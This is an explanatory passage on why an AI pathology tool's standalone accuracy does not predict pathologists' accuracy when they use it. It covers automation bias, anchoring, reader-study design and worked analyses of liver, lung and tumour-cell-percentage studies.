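# Why an algorithm's own accuracy does not predict how well pathologists diagnose with it

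## What pathologists see and how joint performance is measured

Pathology is the branch of medicine that identifies disease by examining tissue and cells. Most cancer diagnoses depend on it. A pathologist examines a thin slice of tissue under magnification, diagnoses it, and writes a report that other doctors use to choose a treatment. Over the past two decades, laboratories have begun to scan their slides, and developers have written software that analyses the scans by marking suspected tumour, counting cells or proposing a diagnosis. Developers usually test this software without a pathologist, on slides that experts have already diagnosed. The software's standalone accuracy is how often its output matches the experts' diagnosis.

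In a hospital, a pathologist normally reads the slide too, sees the program's output and then decides. The accuracy of this joint decision can differ considerably between two programs that are equally accurate on their own. *Closing the gap in the clinical adoption of computational pathology* (2025) reports that the number of published AI tools for pathology has grown more than a hundredfold in ten years, but few departments work fully digitally and most of the tools still see little clinical use.

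### From glass slide to signed report

In a prostate biopsy, for example, a urologist removes thin cores of tissue with a needle. Technicians preserve the tissue, embed it in wax, slice it, mount the slices on glass and stain them with haematoxylin and eosin, the routine dyes. A scanner then captures thousands of small image tiles and joins them into a whole-slide image, a high-resolution scan of the entire slide that takes up one to two gigabytes (Wang and Odabachian, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*). The pathologist reads this image on a screen and can move around it and magnify it. If the routine stain leaves doubt, the pathologist can order immunohistochemistry, an antibody stain that marks chosen proteins and can reveal tumour cells missed on the routine slide. The diagnosis goes into the laboratory's information system and then into the patient's record.

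A hospital laboratory in Antwerp added an algorithm to this chain in 2023. *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* (Deman, Broeckx and colleagues, 2025) describes what the pathologists there see. Coloured heatmaps lie over the slide image, and part of the report form already contains the algorithm's findings. The system sends the report on only after the pathologist has reviewed the findings, corrected them where necessary and validated the report. The laboratory then ordered fewer antibody stains and finished biopsies faster. These are real gains, but they don't show whether the diagnoses became more accurate.

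Software can also enter earlier or later than it does in Antwerp. Before anyone opens the slide, it can move urgent cases up the queue or order extra tests, two of the roles listed in *Human–machine interaction in computational cancer pathology* (Syrnioti, Polónia and colleagues, 2024). Later, it can act as a second observer, flagging features that the pathologist may have overlooked. The timing affects how independently the pathologist can judge the case. A pathologist who reaches a diagnosis before seeing the output can compare the two, whereas one who sees the heatmap first has no independent diagnosis to compare it with. If the software wrongly puts a slide at the bottom of the queue, the slide may wait for days before any pathologist can notice the error.

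The output takes several forms. A label assigns the tissue to a category, such as benign or malignant. A score gives a quantity, such as the percentage of tumour cells. An outline traces the border of a structure, and a heatmap colours the regions that contributed to the result or that look suspicious. Some programs add a confidence score, which may not match the algorithm's chance of being right. If it does match, so that outputs with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time, the algorithm is called calibrated. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes a bone marrow cell that a model rates 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be something else. A display that shows only the more likely label hides how close the two probabilities were. Abstention avoids this by giving no single answer when the algorithm's uncertainty exceeds a set limit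 and sending the case to an expert.

Small display details also matter. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that a clinician's performance with software that marks radiology images may depend on when the marks appear, their size and shape, how many there are, and whether the user knows which abnormalities they are for.

An override is the pathologist's decision to reject or change the algorithm's output. In Antwerp, the pathologist does this by editing a form that the software has partly filled in. Overriding takes more work in other systems, such as the simulated prescribing system that Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built for *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, where a user who disagreed with a drug alert had to enter a reason before going ahead. Gitau argues for interfaces that make disagreement easy, and for requiring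 explicit confirmation before a recommendation enters the record.

### Names for the ways it goes wrong

Automation bias means relying too much on a machine's output. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the user accepts a wrong output, as when the software colours a benign, inflamed gland as cancer and the pathologist agrees. In an omission error, the user misses something because the system did not flag it, such as a few tumour cells in a corner that the heatmap left blank.

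The prescribing experiment shows how large the effect can be, at least among novices. Lyell and colleagues gave 120 senior medical students scenarios that each contained one dangerous prescription. The students missed it in 49% of scenarios without alerts and in 8% with correct alerts. When the system flagged a safe drug instead of the dangerous one, they missed it in 78%. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference.

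In a negative consultation, a reader changes a correct initial judgement to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. The term is stricter than commission error, which includes cases the pathologist would have got wrong anyway, so identifying a negative consultation requires a record of the earlier, correct answer. Syrnioti and colleagues cite a prostate biopsy study in which pathologists made such changes in a small number of cases. Anchoring is the pull of a suggested value, right or wrong, on the final judgement, and it matters most for estimates on a scale. For example, a pathologist who would have written 30% tumour cells might see 60% on the screen and settle on 45%. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, treat anchoring as closely related to automation bias because both involve giving too much weight to the machine's suggestion.

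### How a reader study works

Researchers measure the joint decision with a reader study, in which several pathologists read the same cases without the algorithm's output (unassisted reading) and with it (assisted reading). The researchers score both sets of answers against a reference standard, the diagnosis they treat as correct. They usually report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that readers call positive, and specificity, the share of disease-free cases that readers call negative.

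Pathologists vary in skill and slides vary in difficulty, so a comparison between two separate groups of pathologists would need many pathologists and many slides. A crossover design needs fewer because each pathologist reads every case under both conditions. However, a pathologist may recognise an unusual slide from the first reading, so researchers shuffle the slides and leave time for memories to fade, called a washout period, before the second. In radiology this gap is often at least a month, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, which also recommends that readers not know how common disease is among the test cases.

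*Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Digital System for Histologic Classification* (2021) compared how pathologists classified colorectal polyps with an ordinary microscope and with a digital system that included an algorithm. Fifteen pathologists, seven of them still in training, classified 100 slides twice. The researchers randomly assigned eight to begin with the microscope and seven to begin with the digital system, then had everyone switch after at least 12 weeks. People improve with practice, so varying the order spread that improvement across both conditions. However, the design cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of viewing slides on a screen instead of through a microscope.

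Rosbach and colleagues used a simpler order for their experiment on tumour cell percentages, in which everyone worked unassisted first and assisted two weeks later. Counting negative consultations requires a first judgement made without the algorithm's influence, and this order provides one. However, any benefit from practice would also improve the assisted results.

Reader studies also take place outside the clinic, where no patient is waiting and the researchers choose the cases. According to the FDA guidance, a laboratory can hardly duplicate clinical conditions, but a trial in real practice may need an impractical number of patients when the disease is rare.

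### When the reference standard is itself in doubt

All these scores require a correct answer to compare against. A common way to obtain one is a panel of independent experts who do not take part as readers, as *G4 & the balanced metric family* (2024) describes. But experts can disagree, as Gitau shows with bone marrow smears. A diagnosis of myeloma, a blood cancer, requires that abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the marrow, and experienced haematologists differ over what counts as a plasma cell. A majority vote turns a two-to-one split into a definite label, and the dataset does not record that the cell was borderline. According to Gitau, an accuracy of 94% against such labels measures agreement with one group's consensus. Gitau recommends that researchers publish how often their experts disagreed, or keep the disagreement in the labels as probabilities. An antibody stain can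 be a firmer reference for whether tumour cells are present, but it helps less with disputes over grade.

Doubtful reference labels matter most on slides where the algorithm disagrees with them. Suppose the algorithm and the reference panel disagree on 100 of 1,000 slides, and the panel was wrong on 20 of those. Correcting the labels would raise the algorithm's measured accuracy by only two percentage points. But those 20 slides are a fifth of the cases used to measure how pathologists respond to wrong outputs, and a pathologist who correctly agreed with the algorithm on them would be counted as misled.

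### The arithmetic of the pair

Why that small group of cases carries so much weight follows from a simple identity. Let p be the share of cases the algorithm gets right. Let a_right be the pathologist's assisted accuracy on those cases, and a_wrong the pathologist's assisted accuracy on the cases the algorithm gets wrong. Then:

assisted accuracy = p × a_right + (1 − p) × a_wrong

This is true by arithmetic for any set of cases with right and wrong answers. Testing the algorithm alone measures p but not the other two terms.

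Suppose algorithms A and B are each 90% accurate, and pathologists using either one reach the right diagnosis in 97% of the cases it gets right. The algorithms differ only in how often pathologists reach the right diagnosis when the output is wrong.

| Per 1,000 cases | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Output right | 900 | 900 |
| Pathologist also right (a_right = 0.97) | 873 | 873 |
| Output wrong | 100 | 100 |
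| Pathologist right anyway | 90 (a_wrong = 0.90) | 40 (a_wrong = 0.40) |
| Accuracy of the pair | 96.3% | 91.3% |

If the same pathologists reach 93% unassisted, A adds 3.3 percentage points and B takes away 1.7. The break-even value of a_wrong is 0.57; below that, the hospital would do better without the software. A more accurate algorithm does not necessarily fix the problem. If B's standalone accuracy rose to 95% and nothing else changed, the pair would reach 94.2%, which is better than working unassisted but still worse than working with the less accurate A. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) makes the same point formally and proposes training models to optimize team performance, with an objective that accounts for the human's accuracy, the effort required and the consequences of mistakes.

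A missed cancer and a false alarm do different harm, so it is often better to apply the identity separately to diseased and disease-free cases, which gives assisted sensitivity and assisted specificity. The identity also helps in interpreting experiments with an artificially high number of machine errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 12 of 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Radiologists' accuracy on the wrong ones dropped from about 80% to between 20% and 46%, depending on experience. Because 30% is an unrealistic error rate for a clinic, one can put a realistic p into the formula and keep the measured a_right and a_wrong. However, a_wrong may fall as errors become rarer and readers get used to agreeing.

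The Antwerp laboratory checked its algorithm on only 20 cases, and it agreed with the reference diagnosis in all of them. That result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. Because the algorithm made no errors in the test, the results cannot be used to estimate a_wrong.

How well a pair appears to perform also depends on what it is compared with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI across many fields. Pairs beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, pairs scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better partner working alone. The estimates vary widely between experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so the averages predict little about any one pathology tool. The same researchers' earlier analysis, *When Are Combinations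 of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), covered mostly older kinds of AI. It found that pairs outperformed the human alone when the human was the stronger partner, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. For a hospital that will keep its pathologists in any case, unassisted reading is the natural baseline. Comparing the pair with the better partner shows whether the pair loses accuracy that one partner could have achieved alone, and how much.

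### What moves a_wrong

A low a_wrong may mean that the algorithm misled pathologists, or only that those slides were hard. Comparing a_wrong with the pathologists' unassisted accuracy on the same slides helps distinguish these explanations. That unassisted accuracy depends on whether pathologists and the algorithm err on the same cases.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measures this as the correlation, across cases, between the human being wrong and the machine being wrong. In the invented example, if the correlation is zero, unassisted pathologists get 93 of algorithm B's 100 failures right. With B they get 40 right, 53 fewer because of its wrong output. If the correlation is about 0.43, they would get only 60 right unassisted, so the wrong output accounts for a loss of 20. The pathologists and B together score 91.3% in both cases, but the remedies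 differ. In a hospital where the correlation is zero, the pathologists need a reason to distrust the output, while in one where it is about 0.43, both they and the algorithm need help with the same difficult tissue.

Guo and colleagues also prove that above a certain correlation, no rule for combining the two answers and their confidence levels can beat the better partner. They tested the theory on everyday image classification. Their simple formula for the threshold applies to partners who perform near chance, so it gives no usable figure for a pathologist who is right 93% of the time. The proof also doesn't cover partners who can work out a new answer, as a pathologist can by zooming in again or ordering another stain.

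That second look helps only if the error is visible in the image. A heatmap that colours a normal gland red is easy to check because the pathologist can see the gland under the colour. A missed tumour is harder to catch because nothing marks it, so the pathologist must search the whole slide. Predictions of a molecular alteration from the routine stain are harder still, because the pathologist may have no way to check them by eye. In that case, a_wrong depends on other tests or on luck.

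In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), an experiment with more than 1,500 participants, explanations raised the team's accuracy when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong, even though they are supposed to make errors easier to spot. The two effects nearly cancelled, and no form of explanation did significantly better than showing the AI's confidence. Measuring only average accuracy would have hidden both effects.

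Being able to see the unaltered slide beneath a heatmap helps only if the pathologist looks at it. Deman and colleagues are reassured that the slide always remains available, so that in effect the pathologist assesses every slide both with and without the heatmap, but people don't always use a check that is available. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analyses computer logs from the prescribing experiment, in which a drug reference was one click away. Students spent 34% of their time in the reference when they had no alerts, 18% when the alerts were correct and 27% when they were wrong. Part of the drop is expected, because alerts are meant to save effort, but students who skipped the relevant page were more likely to accept a false alert.

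Seniority only partly protects against automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of research on automated systems generally, found the bias in experts as well as beginners and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Of the students who opened the reference page that contradicted a false alert, 46% still followed the alert. Human-factors researchers call this "looking but not seeing". A viewer log showing that the unmarked slide was open is therefore poor evidence that the pathologist checked it.

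## Liver cancer types: correct and incorrect predictions shift the diagnosis

Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, measured separately how well assisted pathologists did when an algorithm was right and when it was wrong. They asked 11 pathologists at Stanford to distinguish the two most common cancers that begin in the liver. Hepatocellular carcinoma, which develops from the liver's main working cells, accounts for about 70% of cancers that begin there, and cholangiocarcinoma, which develops from the bile ducts, for about 15%. A liver transplant is a widely accepted treatment for the first but often ruled out for the second. Even specialists in gastrointestinal (GI) pathology can find the two cancers hard to tell apart on the routine stain.

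### The tool and the test

The researchers trained a neural network on small image patches from 20 slides and used another 50 slides to tune and check it. To use the tool, a pathologist looked over the whole-slide image, cropped one or more patches of tumour and uploaded them to a web page. Within seconds, the page showed a probability for each cancer and a heatmap of the areas that best fitted each diagnosis. The heatmap became brighter as the model's probability rose, according to a preprint of the same experiment, Uyumazturk, Kiani and colleagues (2019), *Deep Learning for the Digital Pathologic Diagnosis of Cholangiocarcinoma and Hepatocellular Carcinoma*.

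Pathologists therefore saw the slide before the output and could form an opinion first, although the researchers did not record that opinion. The model's prediction for a slide could also vary, because it depended on which patches the pathologist cropped. Its reported standalone accuracy of 84.2% is an average over the patches these 11 pathologists chose, so it depends partly on their choices.

The test set held 80 slides from 80 patients, half with each cancer. Every pathologist read all 80 twice, at least two weeks apart, with the assistant for half of the slides in the first session and for the other half in the second. This gave 880 pairs of diagnoses, each consisting of one pathologist's unassisted and assisted diagnoses of the same slide. A liver specialist had set the reference standard using antibody stains, scans and clinical records. The pathologists had only the routine slide,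 which made the task harder than in a hospital, where they could have ordered the stains.

The pathologists were right in 790 of 880 readings (89.8%) without the assistant and 804 of 880 (91.4%) with it. The difference of 14 readings was not statistically significant (p = 0.184), meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 18% of the time if the assistant had no effect. The results are consistent with anything from a small harm to a substantial benefit.

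### Right predictions and wrong ones

Kiani and colleagues then split the readings by whether the model's prediction was right (741 of the 880 pairs) or wrong (139), and reported the effect of assistance in each group as an odds ratio.

The odds of a correct diagnosis are the number of correct readings divided by the number of incorrect ones, so a pathologist who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. The odds ratio is the factor by which the assistant multiplies those odds, not the probability of being right. It was 4.289 when the assistant's prediction was right (95% confidence interval 2.360 to 7.794) and 0.253 when it was wrong (0.126 to 0.507). For the pathologist who was right 90% of the time, a right prediction raises the odds to about 39 to 1, or 97.5% accuracy, and a wrong one lowers them to about 2.3 to 1, or 69.5%.

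The two ratios are nearly reciprocals, since 1 divided by 0.253 is about 4, but they have very different effects on the number of correct diagnoses. In this example, correct predictions add 7.5 correct diagnoses per 100 cases, and incorrect predictions remove 20.5. Good readers already diagnose most cases correctly, so they have fewer errors to fix than correct diagnoses to lose. The model therefore has to be right almost three times as often as it is wrong for the gains to offset the losses.

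The underlying counts can be calculated from the published percentages and confidence intervals. With the assistant, pathologists were right in 725 of the 741 readings where the prediction was right (97.8%) and in 79 of the 139 where it was wrong (56.8%). Of their 76 errors, 60 occurred when the prediction was wrong.

### How accurate the model has to be

The same reasoning gives a break-even point for the model's own accuracy, p. Setting assisted accuracy, p × a_right + (1 − p) × a_wrong, equal to unassisted accuracy and solving for p gives:

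break-even accuracy = (unassisted − a_wrong) / (a_right − a_wrong)

On average, assistance helps above that value and harms below it. Kiani and colleagues reported the figures needed for this calculation by tumour grade, which describes how far a tumour has lost the features of its tissue of origin. Grade 1 and 2 tumours still show many of those features, but grade 3 tumours have lost most of them, which makes the two cancers harder to tell apart. For grade 3, the value is (0.76 − 0.310) / (0.947 − 0.310), or about 0.71.

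| | Grades 1 and 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted accuracy | 0.917 | 0.76 |
| Assisted, model right | 0.982 | 0.947 |
| Assisted, model wrong | 0.654 | 0.310 |
| Break-even model accuracy | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Model's actual accuracy (from the counts) | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Correct readings, unassisted | 706 of 770 | 84 of 110 |
| Correct readings, assisted | 722 of 770 | 82 of 110 |

The model needs less accuracy to help with grade 3 tumours because pathologists working alone make more mistakes on them, so correct predictions can fix more errors. But the model was much less accurate on those slides and fell just short of the accuracy it needed. With its predictions, pathologists got 16 more readings right on the easier tumours but two fewer on the grade 3 ones.

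Two readings out of 110 is a tiny difference, and the grade 3 figures come from only ten slides. The confidence interval for the 0.310 runs from 0.185 to 0.480, which alone puts the break-even point anywhere between 0.60 and 0.75. The uncertainty is actually larger, because the interval was calculated as if the eleven readings of each slide came from eleven different slides.

The formula also assumes that unassisted pathologists are equally accurate on the cases the model gets right and the cases it gets wrong. When the same tissue is difficult for both pathologists and the model, the formula counts errors that pathologists would have made anyway as effects of the wrong prediction.

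The liver data show some of this overlap. Working backwards from the odds ratios puts unassisted accuracy at roughly 91% where the model was right and 84% where it was wrong. These are approximations, because the published ratios come from a regression that adjusts for differences between pathologists and between slides. A version of the formula that drops the assumption uses the gain and the loss separately:

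break-even accuracy = loss / (gain + loss)

Here the gain is the rise in pathologists' accuracy on cases the model gets right, and the loss is the fall on cases it gets wrong, each measured against their unassisted accuracy on the same cases. For the liver study as a whole, both versions give a break-even point of about 0.80, so the assumption made little difference there.

It matters more for another of the paper's suggestions. Kiani and colleagues thought that pathologists might have relied more heavily on the model for difficult cases, because accuracy with a wrong prediction was only 0.310 on grade 3 tumours. But accuracy on those tumours was already lower without assistance. Compared with unassisted diagnosis of the same grade, wrong predictions multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 0.14 on grade 3 and 0.17 on grades 1 and 2. This small difference could disappear if the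 model's grade 3 failures were especially hard slides. The pathologists may have relied on the model about equally for all grades and been less able to diagnose the difficult tumours on their own.

### How a weaker model could help

The model alone was 84.2% accurate and the pathologists alone 89.8%, but pathologists using the model scored slightly higher than either. A less accurate model can help if it is right on some of the cases pathologists get wrong, and if they reject enough of its mistakes. The pathologists still reached the right answer in more than half of the readings where the model was wrong.

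Kiani and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between the model's score and its usefulness. First, they counted any probability above 0.5 as a definite answer, so a 52% prediction for the wrong cancer scored as an error, even though the pathologists saw the 52% and could discount it. Second, the software required at least one patch even when the diagnosis was obvious. Pathologists may have cropped carelessly on those slides, which would lower the model's score in cases where nobody needed its help. Third, the model received only a few patches, while the pathologist saw the whole slide, including the tumour's architecture at low magnification.

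All three explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested none of them. Researchers could check the second by having the model score patches chosen by someone other than these pathologists. If it is right, the model's measured accuracy understates its accuracy on well-chosen patches, and the break-even calculation compares the pathologists with a model whose accuracy their own patch choices had lowered.

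How much the assistant helped also depends on which pathologists are included. In a sensitivity analysis, Kiani and colleagues repeated the main analysis without two pathologists who did not fit their experience groups. Among the other nine (three GI specialists, three specialists in other fields and three trainees), correct readings rose from 635 to 655 out of 720 with the assistant. The odds ratio was 1.499 and just reached significance (p = 0.045, with a confidence interval starting at 1.007).

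This result deserves less weight than the result for all 11 pathologists. Uyumazturk and colleagues' preprint contains no nine-person analysis and concludes that overall accuracy did not improve. That analysis appears only in the later version. It excludes two pathologists, who were the only group whose accuracy fell, from 0.969 to 0.931. The stated reason for excluding them, that their experience was hard to classify, is reasonable. Both had practiced independently for a year in other specialties, after recent general training in which they had seen these liver cancers. But a hospital that installed the tool would also have pathologists like them.

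With the assistant, they got six fewer readings right out of 160, which could be chance. They may also have been too accurate already to benefit, since they made only five errors working alone and the assistant had almost nothing to correct. If they had responded to right and wrong predictions as the whole group did, the model would have needed to be about 98% accurate for the assistant not to lower their accuracy. This explanation calls for caution, though, because the GI specialists started at 0.946 and still got four more readings right with the assistant.

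### The same split in a lung cancer trial

The review *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) calls the liver experiment one of the clearest demonstrations in liver pathology that AI can both help and harm, and notes that few pathology studies have prospectively tested how users behave. A much larger experiment on lung tissue now provides the same breakdown. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists read 658 cases with and without a model's prediction, four weeks apart and in randomised order. In four tasks, the pathologists separated tumours that had started in the lung from those that had spread there, judged whether uncertain frozen sections (tissue frozen for quick diagnosis during surgery) were malignant, distinguished two types of lung cancer, and named the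 organ where a tumour had started.

The two studies ended with almost the same assisted accuracy, and reached it in opposite ways.

| | Liver study (2020) | Lung trial (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 84.2% | 97.7% |
| Unassisted pathologists | 89.8% | 83.2% |
| Assisted pathologists | 91.4% | 91.7% |
| Assisted, model right | 97.8% | 93.3% |
| Assisted, model wrong | 56.8% | 21.7% |
| Assisted errors made with a right prediction on screen | 16 of 76 | 344 of 438 |

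In the lung trial, assistance raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, a statistically significant gain, and cut the median time per case from 95 to 76 seconds. But the assisted pathologists were still six points less accurate than the model alone, mostly because they did not accept some of its correct predictions. In 797 readings, the model was right and the unassisted pathologists were wrong. After seeing the model's answer, they corrected 473 of these and left 324 wrong. The liver pathologists' errors came mainly from their model's wrong predictions, so a warning about doubtful outputs would have helped them more than it would have helped the lung pathologists, who needed reasons to trust a model that was usually right.

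Wrong predictions from the lung model lowered pathologists' accuracy from 28% unassisted (34 of 120 readings) to 21.7% assisted, a much smaller loss than the 21.7% alone would suggest. Unassisted accuracy on the other cases was 84.5%. The final diagnosis matched the model's wrong answer in 93 of the 120 readings, but in 81 of those 93 the same pathologist had also been wrong without the model. Something similar may explain a result for laryngeal biopsies in Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, where the model had also been wrong in 19 of the 35 readings in which assisted pathologists missed a carcinoma.

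The simple break-even formula greatly overestimates how accurate the model needs to be here. It gives about 0.86, because it assumes that pathologists working alone would have correctly diagnosed 83% of the cases the model got wrong. With their actual unassisted accuracy, the break-even point drops to about 0.43. This doesn't justify installing a model that is right 43% of the time, because such a model would also fail on many easy cases that pathologists would otherwise get right, and they would soon start ignoring its predictions. The calculation shows only that this model's mistakes fell on cases where they could do little extra harm.

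The 120 wrong outputs also come from only 15 cases, because each case had one fixed prediction and was read by eight people. Thirteen of the 15 were in the third of cases that unassisted pathologists found hardest. An accuracy of 28% on mostly two-way choices is worse than guessing, which suggests that the same features misled both people and the model, or that the slide did not contain the answer. The second explanation is a real possibility for frozen sections, because the reference diagnosis came from tissue processed more carefully after the operation.

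Another hospital might see more errors and different ones. When Guo, Zhang and colleagues tested the model on surgical specimens from two other hospitals, it was worse at separating tumours that began in the lung from those that had spread there. The area under the curve, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, was 0.09 and 0.12 lower than on the internal test set. All eight pathologists in the trial worked at one hospital.

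### Counting the diagnoses that wrong advice cost

In 12 readings of the lung trial, a pathologist was right unassisted and wrong when shown a wrong prediction. The paper reports this harm as 0.2% of all 5,264 assisted readings, which describes its frequency across a workload with this model. The 12 readings are also 35% of the 34 in which the model was wrong and the pathologist had been right unassisted. This percentage shows how easily a wrong prediction changes a right answer. Rosbach and colleagues found negative consultations at a rate of about 7% in their experiment on tumour cell percentages, but we can infer little about susceptibility from such rates without knowing how often the software was wrong.

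Neither percentage strictly counts changes of mind. Half of the lung pathologists read the slides with the model first and without it a month later, and people also give different answers to the same slide on different days. In the lung trial, 32 readings were right without the model and wrong with it. The model's prediction was right in 20 of these, so wrong advice cannot explain them.

This makes some other results difficult to interpret. In *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026), four pathologists judged whether 120 lung cancers had started in the lung or spread there. Assistance raised their accuracy from 85.4% to 95.0%. With it, 67 wrong diagnoses became right and 21 right ones became wrong. The paper labels the 21 as induced by the AI, but it does not report how many of them followed a wrong prediction. Some of the changes in both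 directions may be ordinary inconsistency. The net gain of 46 readings is sound evidence that assistance helped in that experiment, but the 21 new errors could be due to misleading predictions, tired readers or both.

### Keeping the two judgements apart

If pathologists can't reliably tell good advice from bad, one option is to withhold it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice, with one in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The study simulated this procedure using more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets, which included skin cancer and colonoscopy images but no pathology slides.

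People in these datasets were cautious about advice. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they gave up their own correct answer 20% of the time. They therefore distinguished good advice from bad, but weakly. In the lung trial the corresponding figures were 59% and 35%, though those come from readings weeks apart.

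Separate judgements beat advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The gain came entirely from cases the AI got right, where a fresh reader often confirmed its answer. On cases the AI got wrong, separate judgements did about 12 points worse than advice, because the second person tended to make the same mistake. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right 77% of the time. A second pathologist would probably have agreed with the model on cases like the 15 lung failures, which most pathologists also got wrong.

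The procedure also needs a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, which is a serious burden for a laboratory short of pathologists. Part of its advantage may come from having another expert look at the difficult cases. Kiani and colleagues published their experimental results, so researchers could run the same comparison on the liver slides. The readers there were stronger than the model, and a second reader might have caught more of the model's errors.

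## Tumour cell percentages: automation bias and anchoring

The liver and lung pathologists chose between named diagnoses, so they could only accept or reject the model's answer. Pathologists also estimate quantities, and a wrong model output can shift their estimate part of the way towards it. One group of researchers measured this shift for the tumour cell percentage, the share of all cells in an area of tissue that are tumour cells. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) gave the first results, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach and colleagues) extended the analysis to anchoring.

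### Why the percentage matters

Some cancer drugs work only against tumours with particular mutations, so laboratories test DNA extracted from tumour tissue. The extract also contains DNA from normal cells. If 20% of the cells are tumour cells and the mutation is in one of a gene's two copies, only about 10% of the gene copies in the extract carry it. Every test therefore has a minimum tumour cell percentage, below which it may miss a mutation. For direct DNA sequencing, an older method, the minimum is about 25%.

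A pathologist who overestimates the percentage of tumour cells may send a sample that contains too few of them, and a false negative result may then leave the patient without a suitable drug. *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis* points out that underestimating the percentage can lead to an unnecessary repeat biopsy.

The percentage of tumour cells in a sample is hard to estimate by eye. Tumour cells are often larger than the inflammatory cells around them and take up more of the view, but both contain a similar amount of DNA, so the pathologist has to judge the number of nuclei rather than the area the cells cover. Counting every cell would take too long. *Neoplastic cell percentage estimation in tissue samples for molecular oncology* (Dufraing, van Krieken and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier studies found pathologists' estimates differ by as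 much as 20% on average. In *The estimation of tumor cell percentage for molecular testing by pathologists* (2014), pathologists wrongly judged that a sample held enough tumour cells in 27 of 72 observations (38%). Software that detects and counts cells could plausibly do better.

### The experiment

Twenty-eight people completed both rounds: 25 pathologists, two trainees and one member of a pathology department who was not a doctor. Fifteen had more than 15 years of experience. Each estimated the tumour cell percentage in 20 image patches of breast and colorectal tissue from three public collections, first unassisted and then, two weeks later, with an algorithm's estimate on the screen. That gave 560 assisted estimates. The screen also showed one cell that the algorithm had classed as tumour and one that it had classed as normal. Participants could switch on coloured dots marking every cell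 the algorithm had detected.

The mistakes came from a real algorithm, which the researchers had trained on only one of the three collections. It detected cells very accurately in about half of the patches and made large errors in the rest, much as a commercial product might in a laboratory whose slides look different from its training data.

In each round, half of the patches came with a 10-second countdown. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended. The researchers varied whether participants began with or without the countdown, but the unassisted round always came first.

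### How far the estimates moved

Psychologists measure the influence of a suggestion with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a pathologist first estimates 30%, sees the algorithm's estimate of 60% and revises to 45%, the weight is 15/30, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, 1 means the pathologist adopted it completely, and a negative value means the pathologist moved away from it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate.

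Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the size of the change by that size plus the remaining distance from the new estimate to the advice. The average was 0.51. But the variant ignores the direction of the change. If the same pathologist had dropped from 30% to 15%, away from the algorithm's 60%, the original formula would give −0.5 and the variant 0.25, as if the pathologist had moved a quarter of the way towards the advice.

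They also fitted a regression that predicts an expert's final estimate from the expert's initial estimate and the AI's. The expert's initial estimate received a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. With an initial estimate of 30% and an AI estimate of 60%, those weights give 0.55 × 30 + 0.44 × 60, or about 43%, before adding the regression's constant.

A weight of 0.44 isn't excessive in itself, because anyone with two independent and equally good estimates should average them, giving each a weight of 0.5. In this experiment the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's initial estimate in 297 cases and further from it in 234, so the two were roughly matched. The danger is in giving a bad output as much weight as a good one, which the experts partly avoided. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was better than their own and 0.30 when it was worse, so they still moved almost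 a third of the way towards the worse estimates.

These weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because experts' estimates vary from day to day and there was no second unassisted round to measure that variation. Suppose the true percentage is 50%, an expert first estimates 30%, and the AI gives 55%. Two weeks later, the same expert might estimate 40% without looking at the AI, simply because people seldom make an equally bad estimate twice. The regression would count this change as a move towards the AI.

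In an extreme case, the spurious effect could be as large as the reported one. If experts' errors were independent each time and about as large as the AI's, on patches with widely varying percentages, the regression would give the AI a weight approaching 0.5 even if everyone ignored it. Real experts tend to repeat their own errors, so the spurious part should be smaller, but we can't tell from this design by how much. The contrast between 0.74 and 0.30 has the same weakness, because the researchers sorted the cases by how far off the initial estimate was.

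### How assistance reduced the average error and still cost correct answers

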